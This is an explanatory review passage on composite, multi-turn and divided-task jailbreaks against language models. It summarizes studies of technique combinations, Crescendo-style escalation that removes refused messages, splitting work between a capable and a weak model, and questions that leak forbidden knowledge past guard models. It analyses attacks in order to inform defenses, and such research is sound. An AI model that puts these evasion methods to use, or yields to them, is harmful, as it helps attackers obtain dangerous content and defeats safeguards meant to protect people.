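Jailbreak techniques are easy to combine because most are just text. One prompt can place a request inside a story, put part of it in code and specify the form of the answer. A composite attack, which uses two or more techniques in one attempt, is the closest counterpart in language models to the blends that Tramèr and Boneh tried on image classifiers.

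### Two weaknesses in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early explanation of why such attacks work. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which newer models have since replaced, and proposed two ways safety training fails.

Some jailbreaks exploit what researchers call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. If training penalized those responses more heavily than the harmful answer, the model may give the harmful answer.

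The other is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general skills from text that is far larger in volume and more varied than the examples used in safety training. It may therefore learn to read an encoding or a rare language that those examples never covered. A harmful request in that form can succeed because the model understands it but has not learned to refuse it.

A single prompt can combine encoding with constraints on the answer. Encoding makes the request less like the examples on which the model learned to refuse, and the constraints work against any remaining tendency to refuse. Safety training that is just strong enough to withstand either technique alone may not withstand both together.

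Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, and labeled the answers by hand. These are the shares of requests on which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint on the answer | 22% | 0% |
| A different constraint on the answer | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding | 34% | 38% |
| All three | 56% | 66% |
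| All three, plus a constraint on style | 69% | 84% |
| All four, plus constraints on content and format | 94% | 81% |

The largest combined attack did about as well on 317 further requests that were not used to design the attacks, succeeding on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

A composite can have a higher average success rate than each of its parts without succeeding on any request where they all fail. The parts may succeed on different requests, in which case an attacker could do just as well by trying them one at a time. On GPT-4, the three basic techniques could between them have succeeded on up to 81% of the requests, compared with 56% for the combination. On Claude, they succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests, so on 17 at most, while the combination succeeded on 21. At least four requests therefore failed with every technique alone but succeeded with the combination. That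 is a small number, but it shows that a model can resist techniques separately and still fail against them together.

The composites did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable of the three models. It couldn't follow encoded requests, and 91% of its responses to one encoding attack were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to them because it was more capable. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards may need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't recognize a harmful message it can't decode.

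Training a model against every combination is impractical. There are 4,095 ways to choose one or more techniques from a list of 12, and over a billion from a list of 30, before counting different orders and wordings. Training a model against one class of technique may also leave it vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3 refused every request in the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless request presented that way. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against it.

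But developers don't have to train a model on every combination if it learns to recognize a harmful request in any form. The number of combinations is a serious problem mainly for safeguards that recognize particular techniques. Developers can only find out how well a model has learned to recognize harmful requests in general by testing it on combinations it has not seen.

### Gains over a single technique

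In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa reported that combining techniques raised the attack success rate against gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, from 14.3% for a single technique to 71.4% for a composite. They used 70 requests, ten in each of seven harm categories, but the percentages match counts of categories. The single technique succeeded in one of the seven and the composite in five. They do not state how many of the ten requests had to succeed for a category to count.

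The composite used a formatting technique, an assigned role and an added side task:

| Techniques used | Successful categories |
|---|---|
| Formatting alone | 1 of 7 |
| Formatting and role | 2 of 7 |
| Role and side task | 3 of 7 |
| Formatting and side task | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 7 |

Only the formatting technique has a result for its use alone, so the side task might have succeeded in five categories by itself. In that case, combining it with the others would have added nothing. Adding the role to the best pair did not change the total.

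Shida and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks leave the model less capacity to reason about safety, but they did not measure this. They propose flagging unusually complex prompts for further checks. That might catch some combined attacks, but programmers and researchers also write long, complicated prompts, so a developer would have to watch for false refusals.

In May 2026, Bugnot, Choio and colleagues published *Compositional Jailbreaking*, a much larger comparison with results for every technique alone. They tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 common techniques on 520 harmful requests. A language model rewrote each request using one technique, then rewrote the result using the other. The targets were three older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

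A pair had to meet two criteria to count as a real gain. Completeness requires both techniques to be recognizable in the final prompt, since otherwise the attack is not really a combination. Validity requires the pair to do better than either technique alone:

success rate of the pair > the higher of the two single success rates

Only 5–14% of the pairs met both criteria, depending on the model, and no pair did so on all three models.

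Many combinations failed because one rewriting step interfered with the other. When the first step altered individual characters, most pairs produced no prompts in which both techniques were recognizable. Techniques that altered the argument but left the text readable remained recognizable much more often.

Other pairs kept both techniques but gained nothing. Fictional framing was by far the strongest technique, with success rates of 47–70% alone, while the average over all 12 was 7–15%. Combining it with a weak technique often worked better than the weak technique alone but worse than fictional framing alone. A tester who compared such a pair only with the weaker technique would have wrongly concluded that combining the two helped. One group of pairs kept both techniques in about 338 of the 520 prompts on average but succeeded on less than 1% of them.

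The range of 5–14% is a rough estimate. Bugnot and colleagues left out about half of the pairs because they had too few complete prompts, so the share among the remaining pairs was roughly twice as high. But they counted any improvement, however small, and some of these may be due to chance. They also measured each pair only on its complete prompts but each single technique on all 520, so the two rates cover different requests.

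The validity test also excludes some combinations that should worry a developer. Suppose technique A succeeds on 50 requests out of 100, B on 10 others, and the pair on 30 where neither works alone. The pair fails the validity test because 30 is less than 50, but it defeats the model on 30 requests that separate tests would have marked as safe. A developer would need to compare results for each request, rather than averages, to see this.

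The interference may also be weaker in attacks on newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse Anthropic's models did on difficult questions placed inside 28 jailbreaks, which ranged from single techniques to elaborate composites. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. Longer jailbreaks generally lowered scores more, and scores fell more on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning than on tasks that needed only recall.

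As models improve, a confusing combination of jailbreak techniques is therefore less likely to make their answers worse. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of quality when arguing that a model is safe. They mostly measured what a model could still do while jailbroken, so the finding doesn't mean that combining techniques makes a safeguard easier to bypass. A more capable model may also be better at recognizing the attack.

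### FAR.AI's test of 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested the leading companies' flagship models in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests and defines a Minimal Standard for safeguards. To meet it, developers must protect their models against widely available jailbreaks in the most dangerous domains, using defenses that other companies already have in place. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but failing it means that the developer could have provided more protection.

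The tests used 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published research, code and online communities:

- 23 core strategies, each of which carries the harmful request and can work as an attack alone
- 21 additions, such as an assigned role
- 17 transformations, such as an encoding
- 6 scripted follow-up messages

Each attack had one core strategy, any number of additions, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. Any addition could be included or left out, so the additions alone allowed about two million selections. After the testers excluded invalid combinations, more than 10^8 variants remained. They allowed only one transformation because chaining several tended to produce prompts that models couldn't read.

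This construction differs from the chains Bugnot and colleagues used. Its building blocks can go in different parts of the input, such as the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the user's message, so adding one need not overwrite another.

FAR.AI drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly. The testers ran them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Because running every variant on every request would have cost too much, they used three stages for each model and domain:

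1. The variant had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 different requests.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 requests, which is 54 of them.

A variant that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The short first stage discards most weak variants but few strong ones. If results on different requests are independent, a variant that works on three-quarters of requests passes this stage about 97% of the time, and one that works on a quarter passes about 11%.

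The results divided the models into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-built variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These totals count a variant once if it was universal in at least one domain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also yielded no universal variants. None of the expert-built universal jailbreaks for biology that had worked on Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 yielded similar or larger numbers of universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

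An expert-built variant was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. But the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains ranked in nearly the same order by success rate for both kinds of variant, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search was therefore good at finding where a model was weak but greatly understated how often a skilled attacker would succeed there.

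The expert did better partly by avoiding building blocks that didn't help. The building blocks that the expert used much more often than random search all raised the success rate, while some that the expert avoided had little effect or lowered it. Adding another technique can make an attack worse, as Bugnot and colleagues also found.

Many composites got past two companies' safeguards, while two other companies' safeguards stopped all the composites in the test. The counts do not measure how much of the success came from combining techniques, because some core strategies might have done well alone, and the effect of adding one building block is an average over many variants.

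The automated scoring probably undercounted jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses as jailbreaks. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the scoring missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average.

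The errors can't have been spread quite that evenly, because some attacks reached the threshold for biology on Grok 4.3. Random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the scoring makes that result less reassuring than it looks. Both companies' systems also blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model produced an answer, which is evidence of real protection.

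The two models that withstood every attack blocked plain requests at different points. Anthropic's system blocked all of them before Fable 5 produced an answer. OpenAI's system blocked most biological and cyber requests that early, but few or none of the chemical ones, so GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance in chemistry probably depended more on the model's own refusals or on later checks.

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, they estimate at least about $14,000, if one exists in the pool at all. These figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, and they vary with the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives $24 for Grok's weakest domain, while the lowest figure for Grok in one of the report's tables is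 $102. The more than hundredfold gap between Grok and the other two models is more informative than any one price.

### Attackers who use feedback

FAR.AI's testers fixed every prompt in advance, including the follow-up messages, so the tests excluded adaptive methods. Timm and colleagues left these methods for later versions because running them on so many variants and requests would cost too much. But they acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models in which the tests found no universal jailbreaks.

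*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides evidence from outside that test on what adaptive attackers can do to Anthropic's models. Franco first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from cybercrime to misinformation. An attacker model wrote the adaptive and persuasive prompts without help from a human expert. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

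| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many versions of a prompt | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewriting, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two older models with fixed templates, which used well-known techniques such as encodings and role-play. Adaptive attacks, in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, did far better, though they were tested on only some of the requests. Most of their successes came in the first one or two steps. The attacker model can also combine techniques as it rewrites, but the study did not measure how much this contributed.

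Fable 5's low rates partly reflect how often it gave no answer. It answered 56% of the attempts in the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full on all three models, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, the prompt search succeeded on about 10% with both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and on 12% with Fable 5.1. Giving no answer is a good defense against a harmful request, but a model that gets low rates this way may also refuse many harmless requests, which the study did not measure.

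For the single persuasive rewriting, the differences remained among answered attempts, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Fable 5.1 was therefore much easier to persuade than the model it replaced. Part of the difference may come from the newer attacker model, which Franco used against Fable 5.1 but not against Fable 5.

These results are compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. FAR.AI looked for a fixed attack that worked on at least 75% of requests in a very dangerous domain, while Franco counted individual successes over a much wider range of harms. A model can resist every universal jailbreak in a test and still give some harmful answers to an attacker who adjusts the prompt for each request. Franco also tested the models through a hosted service and did not simulate all the protections of a finished product, such as account monitoring.

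*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) turned 47 known jailbreak methods into programs. An AI agent then revised these programs, combined them in pairs or wrote new ones. It tested each candidate on 50 harmful requests against four models, studied the failures and tried again. It kept only candidates that improved on the methods they came from.

The 15 combinations beat the stronger of their two parent methods by 10.7 percentage points on average. Much of this improvement may come from feedback rather than from combining, because the agent also refined each combination after seeing how the models responded. Refining single methods in the same way raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. On a separate set of 50 requests and seven models, the best refined single method averaged 88.0% and the best combination 87.4%.

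As in the May study, success on one model did not reliably predict success on another. One combination averaged 97% on the models the agent used to develop it but only 24% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was not among them. An attacker can work around this by keeping several methods and trying them in turn. When coding agents could choose and adapt the methods, with up to ten queries per request, they succeeded on all 50 requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

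The attacks in this study got past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards on every request, while none of FAR.AI's 1,500 variants did. Ma and colleagues used a general set of harmful requests, where developers may have weaker safeguards than in the domains FAR.AI chose. Their attackers could also learn from each response and needed only one success in ten queries. The agent had developed its methods partly on GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family that may share some of Sol's weaknesses. The result suggests that passing FAR.AI's test is weak evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks on other kinds of request, but it does not show that Sol would fail that test.

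### What testing combinations can establish

Combining techniques seems to help most when they exploit different weaknesses, don't undo each other and leave a prompt that the target can still follow. Random pairs often don't meet these conditions, which helps explain why Bugnot and colleagues found so few gains. But an attacker doesn't need most combinations to work, because an expert can choose promising ones from experience and an automated attacker can discard the failures.

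A technique's success rate when used alone is a poor guide to which combinations will work. Ma and colleagues' system chose methods to combine based on how well earlier combinations that included them had performed, because a method with modest results may contain a part that strengthens others. A developer who drops a technique from the test suite because it no longer works by itself may therefore miss a combination in which it still helps.

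Testing combinations of jailbreak techniques is better than testing each technique alone, and it need not take many resources. FAR.AI's random search found the same weak domains as the expert did. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test combinations as well as individual jailbreaks. Finding even one universal jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail.

Finding no universal jailbreaks proves much less than finding one. If a share r of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − r)^1000. That chance is about 5% when r is 0.3%, so finding none rules out a share above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But 0.3% of 10^8 variants is 300,000, so about that many universal jailbreaks could still exist. The 500 expert-built variants make so high a number less likely, but they don't give a comparable bound because one person chose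 them and they aren't a random sample. Neither set covers techniques missing from the list of building blocks.

Developers can also train better safeguards on the attacks they find. But a good score on the same building blocks may then show only that the safeguards have learned to recognize them. A better test of generalization would keep some building blocks out of training and then try combinations that contain them. It would also include attackers who can respond to refusals, since both recent studies found harmful answers that FAR.AI's fixed prompts were not designed to find.

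## Harmful tasks divided among turns, models and tools

A composite prompt contains the whole harmful request, so a good enough safeguard could recognize it. An attacker can instead split the task across several messages, models or tools, so that no single check receives all of it. A safeguard can then judge every part correctly and still fail to prevent the harm, much as both hospitals met the privacy standard but their tables together revealed Maria's diagnosis.

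Lowering the threshold for blocking requests helps only if the parts of a divided task look at least slightly suspicious. Many don't, because students and professionals ask the same questions for ordinary reasons.

A filter on outputs can catch a divided task only if the model produces something harmful along the way. In a conversation that escalates gradually, each message may look harmless, but the model's last answer is usually what the attacker wanted, so the filter can still catch it. If an attacker collects harmless facts in separate conversations and combines them elsewhere, the harmful result never appears in the model's outputs, and the filter can't detect it.

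### Conversations that escalate

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described an early attack called Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It starts with a harmless question and moves toward the harmful request in small steps, building on the model's own replies. They automated it with GPT-4 as the attacker and ran it ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks, with up to ten turns per run. Against GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs and at least once on 98% of the tasks, while the best rival method succeeded in 40.0% of runs. Against Google's Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of runs and at least once on every task, while the best rival method succeeded in 42.4% of runs.

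Newer models have since replaced both targets. In each run, if the model refused, the program deleted the refused message from the conversation and tried another, up to ten times. On some tasks this made no difference, but on others the attack did poorly without it.

Output filters caught some of these attacks. When Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini chatbot, it worked on the underlying model for all ten tasks, but two of the answers triggered an output filter.

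People were even better at this than programs. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers attack four defenses, all applied to the small model Llama 3 8B. Up to three people separately tried each of 240 harmful requests, with at most 30 minutes per person. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the successes.

Against three of the defenses, the red-teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined. Against the fourth, Cygnet, they succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its designers had reported a rate of 0% for automated attacks. Cygnet had looked stronger than a related defense under automated attack, but the red-teamers broke it more often, so a developer relying on automated scores would have chosen the defense that was weaker against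 people.

About 92% of the successful attacks on these requests took more than one turn. This doesn't show that the extra turns were responsible, because the people differed from the programs in other ways too, and nobody had to work within a single turn. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the people with the programs. They also tested the defended models without guard models or other filters, so the results don't show how well the models would have resisted attacks with those protections added.

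Crescendo also got past a circuit-breaker defense, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested this with 20 automated attacks for each of ten harmful goals and concluded that the defense does not generalize well from single prompts to conversations.

### Extra turns or extra attempts

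A longer conversation gives an attacker more context to build on, but also more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reported a success rate of 86% within five turns, compared with 35% for a single turn. If five separate prompts each had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. Five fresh prompts might therefore have done just as well, although they would probably have done somewhat worse, since some requests are harder than others and repeated attempts at a hard one tend to fail together. The two reported rates aren't enough to tell whether the added context helped.

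Other results suggest that multiple turns do help. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared only first attempts and found that, for the same harmful goals, conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, and longer conversations more often than shorter ones. But a different attack program wrote the single prompts, so part of the gap may reflect how well each program writes. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and Yang, 2026) trained a model to conduct such conversations. That model succeeded on the first attempt 80.1% of the time on average across three target models, so high success rates don't depend on restarting the conversation.

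But an attack found through conversation may still work as a single prompt. *M2S* (2025) took the successful human attacks that Li and colleagues had collected and condensed each into one prompt. The condensed prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and *M2S* reports gains of up to 17.5 percentage points over the original conversations. Because the red-teamers had already found these attacks through conversation, the result shows that one prompt can be enough to carry out an attack, but it doesn't show that someone could have found that prompt in one try.

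Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much multi-turn attacks depend on the amount of searching. They ran five published methods on 159 harmful requests, first with each method's own settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every method to ten exchanges, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. They also checked what happened if an attack counted as a success only when three different automated judges agreed. These are the shares of requests on which each method succeeded against GPT-5, a model from 2025:

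| Method | Own settings and judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Ten exchanges, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looked strongest at first but came third under the strictest conditions. Across four target models, a smaller budget lowered the success rates of three methods by 12 to 36 points, while Crescendo and foot-in-the-door changed much less. Stricter judging then removed most of foot-in-the-door's successes. The attacks also worked less well on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o. Under the strictest conditions, the best method succeeded on 25.2% of requests with GPT-5 and 67.3% with GPT-4o.

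Much of what the more elaborate methods achieve comes from repetition. When Zhang and colleagues ran one fixed strategy several times with some randomness, it eventually did about as well as a method that planned a different strategy for each run. They did not try single prompts in fresh conversations with the same number of queries, which would have directly tested whether multiple turns matter.

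X-Teaming and Crescendo, the two methods that did best under the strictest conditions, both write each message in response to the conversation so far. This and the results for condensed prompts suggest that multiple turns help mainly because the attacker can learn from the replies. Zhang and colleagues also combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for retrying, and the new attack beat both original methods on 19 of 21 models. A developer who had tested each published method separately would have underestimated the risk.

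### Judging the whole conversation

The obvious defense is to give the guard model the whole conversation, not only the latest message. It can then detect where the conversation is heading, and developers can apply the same check to the model's draft answer before the user sees it. Researchers have started to design safeguards for conversations, such as *THRD* (2026), which requires no further training of the model.

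A guard model can fail to recognize an attack even when it has all the text. *M2S* condenses an entire conversation into a single prompt, and specialized guard models still proved vulnerable to these prompts. Reading the whole conversation removes the attacker's advantage from splitting the request, but the guard model still has to recognize that the pieces together form a harmful request.

The record also has to include messages the user deleted. Many chat products let people edit or resend a message, and Crescendo used this to remove refusals from the conversation. A guard model that reads only the remaining messages would miss the failed attempts.

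Rechecking the whole conversation after each turn takes more computing power than checking only the newest message. For ten messages of equal length, rechecking everything means processing 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 messages' worth of text instead of ten. Developers can reduce this by storing earlier computations or checking less often, but the less frequent checks may come too late.

Repeated checks can also cause more false refusals. If each check wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless conversations, 20 checks could flag up to 4%. The total would probably be lower because consecutive checks cover nearly the same text and tend to make the same errors. Long conversations about medicine, crime fiction or computer security would be wrongly flagged most often, since they contain more text that a guard model could misclassify.

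Zhang and colleagues built their framework so that researchers can add defenses to it, but their experiments tested only attacks. Their results show that a fair test of a conversation-level safeguard would have to hold fixed the number of retries the attacker gets and how strict the judge is. Otherwise, a safeguard might seem to halve the success rate when fewer retries or a stricter judge caused the drop.

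### Two models that are safe apart

An attacker can use more than one model. The most capable models usually refuse harmful requests, while some weaker ones comply but do the work badly. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. An attacker can give the first to the capable model and the second to the weaker one.

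They tested this on code with deliberate security flaws, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws for each. GPT-4 judged whether the code did its job and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the capable model, refused nearly every time and had a success rate of 0%. The table gives the results for four weaker models, by themselves and in combination with Opus:

| Weaker model | Alone | Alone, with the task divided | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
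|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The middle column is a control in which the task is divided but the same model does both parts. This barely helped Llama 2 70B and made the two Mistral models worse, so Llama's large gain came from combining models with different strengths. Mixtral gained only six points with a second model, probably because it could already do more of the work alone.

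Combining models also raised success rates for other kinds of harm, though the gains varied. On 130 tasks to write hacking scripts, Mixtral succeeded on 10.8% alone, Opus on 1.5%, and the two together on 21.5%. For explicit images of people in unrealistic settings, neither of two image models had a success rate above 2% alone, but together they reached 30%. Jones and colleagues labeled the images themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one.

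They expect the problem to grow as models improve, but the evidence is stronger for improvements to the weaker model than to the more capable one. Replacing Llama 2 13B with the 70B version raised the combined success rate with Opus from 4.0% to 42.7%. But Llama 2 70B succeeded nearly as often with the smallest Claude 3 model (39.0%) as with Opus (42.7%), and each of those two rates has a standard error of almost three points. Language models also wrote the tasks and did most of the judging, so the size of the gains is more uncertain than their direction.

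Opus met the usual safety standard in these experiments because it gave harmless answers to harmless requests, so better refusal training would not have changed the result. Jones and colleagues note that they didn't try very hard to jailbreak the capable models, and that stronger jailbreaks might have worked better on some tasks. Combining models would still work on a model that nobody could jailbreak, so it matters most if jailbreaking becomes difficult.

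They recommend that developers test new models in combination with others already available and repeat the tests after release. A model that was safe in this sense in January may stop being safe in June if another company releases a model that attackers can combine with it.

### Facts collected from harmless answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied inferential adversaries, who ask a model permitted questions and work out the forbidden answer from the replies. These attackers want knowledge, so unlike jailbreakers, they don't need the model to state anything forbidden.

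To measure this, Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. A small language model played the attacker and could question a larger model protected by Llama Guard, a guard model that checked every input and output. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of p₀ before the attack and p₁ afterward, the leakage is

leakage = p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀)

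A rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02, although both are ninefold. The factor p₁ keeps the second score low, because an attacker who is still almost sure of the wrong answer has gained little. An attacker who starts by guessing among four answers and ends up certain of the right one scores 1.39.

They compared an attacker that asked separate harmless-looking questions with one that used PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. Both kinds of attack typically took six exchanges:

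| Attacker and subject | Leakage, separate questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Flags per attack, separate questions | Flags per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Separate questions leaked more in every row, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. They also set off the guard model less often. With Llama 8B as the attacker, an attack on biology produced only 0.03 flags on average, so a provider who closed accounts after several flagged requests would rarely have noticed it.

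These figures probably overstate the practical danger in one respect. They are measured against what the small model knew beforehand, so they include facts that a person could find in a textbook. They show that information gets past the filters, but a developer would also need to know how much of it is hard to get elsewhere.

### A limit on leakage and its price

Glukhov and colleagues then asked what a defense would have to guarantee. Suppose that any single answer leaks at most ε on average, whatever the attacker asks and whichever of a specified set of beliefs the attacker starts with. They prove that for k questions in separate conversations,

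total expected leakage ≤ kε + Σⱼ₌₂ᵏ I(exchange j ; earlier exchanges | forbidden answer)

The first term is the same sum as in basic composition for differential privacy. The second term measures how strongly the answers depend on one another once the forbidden answer is fixed. Here, I stands for mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another.

The second term is necessary because answers that reveal nothing separately can reveal the secret when combined. Suppose the secret is a bit, s. One answer gives a random bit, r, and another gives the exclusive or of r and s. Either answer alone looks random, so ε is 0, but someone with both can recover s. Once s is known, each answer determines the other, so the second term equals one bit, which is the amount the attacker learns. If the model's answers are deterministic or independent given the forbidden answer, the second term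 is zero and the total is at most kε.

One way to keep each answer within ε is to withhold some answers at random. Let L be the most that any single answer could leak on average. The system returns the model's answer with probability

t = min(ε / L, 1)

and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty reply. If an empty reply is worthless to users, the expected usefulness of the system also falls to t times what it was.

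The share of questions the model can answer falls quickly as the number of questions grows. If L is 0.5, the provider allows a total leakage of 1, and the second term is zero, then with ten questions ε is 0.1 for each and the model answers 20% of the time. With 100 questions, it answers 2% of the time. A provider could apply the rule only to sensitive subjects, but honest biologists and chemists would then face nearly all of the refusals.

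More careful designs can't avoid this entirely. Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any mechanism of this kind, a user with exactly the attacker's question can learn at most ε, apart from information that points toward permitted answers. Users with different questions can learn more, so the system's usefulness depends on how much honest users' needs overlap with attackers' needs.

The guarantee is also weaker than that of differential privacy, which holds whatever the attacker already knows. To apply this one, the developer has to list the forbidden questions and the attackers' possible beliefs, then find the largest leakage over all of them and all possible inputs. Nobody can do that exactly for a chatbot. The theorem is more useful for showing how the risk accumulates than for designing a safeguard.

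### Linking requests over time

A cumulative limit works only if the provider can tell which requests belong together. An attacker can open a new conversation for each one, so the provider has to link requests by account, payment details or similarities in subject and timing. It also has to judge what the answers provide when combined, because counting flagged requests misses attackers whose requests are never suspicious enough to flag.

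Linking conversations reduces users' privacy because the provider must keep them for longer, compare them automatically and sometimes have employees read them. A company that deletes conversations promptly to protect its users cannot link them.

Attackers are also rare among users, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and a monitor flags 90 of those and 0.1% of the rest. About 11 in 12 of the roughly 1,090 flagged accounts will belong to innocent people. Closing all the flagged accounts would be unfair, and reviewing them means staff read the private conversations of about a thousand people who did nothing wrong. The provider can flag fewer innocent people by requiring stronger evidence, but then it will also miss more attackers.

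Using several accounts defeats per-account limits, just as it defeats individual privacy budgets. Stricter identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, but they reduce privacy further and don't stop several real people from sharing answers.

Linking fails against the combinations that Jones and colleagues tested if the attacker runs the weaker model on a private computer. The provider of the capable model then sees only the harmless half of the task, and no provider sees the other half. Companies could share records of suspicious accounts, but this would help only when both halves pass through their services and at least one half looks suspicious.

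### Capabilities that are harmful only together

AI agents raise a similar problem, since they act through tools such as file access, web browsers and payment systems. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) models this with a capability hypergraph, which consists of a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule names one or more capabilities and what further capabilities an agent gains by having all of them at the same time. An arrow in an ordinary graph runs from one item to another, but a rule in a hypergraph can require several items at once.

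The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can reach from A. We compute it by starting with A and repeatedly adding the results of every rule whose requirements are met, until nothing new appears. A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F, the set of forbidden capabilities.

Three capabilities are enough to show that safety is not a compositional property. Let the capabilities be u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, with a single rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f:

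- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe

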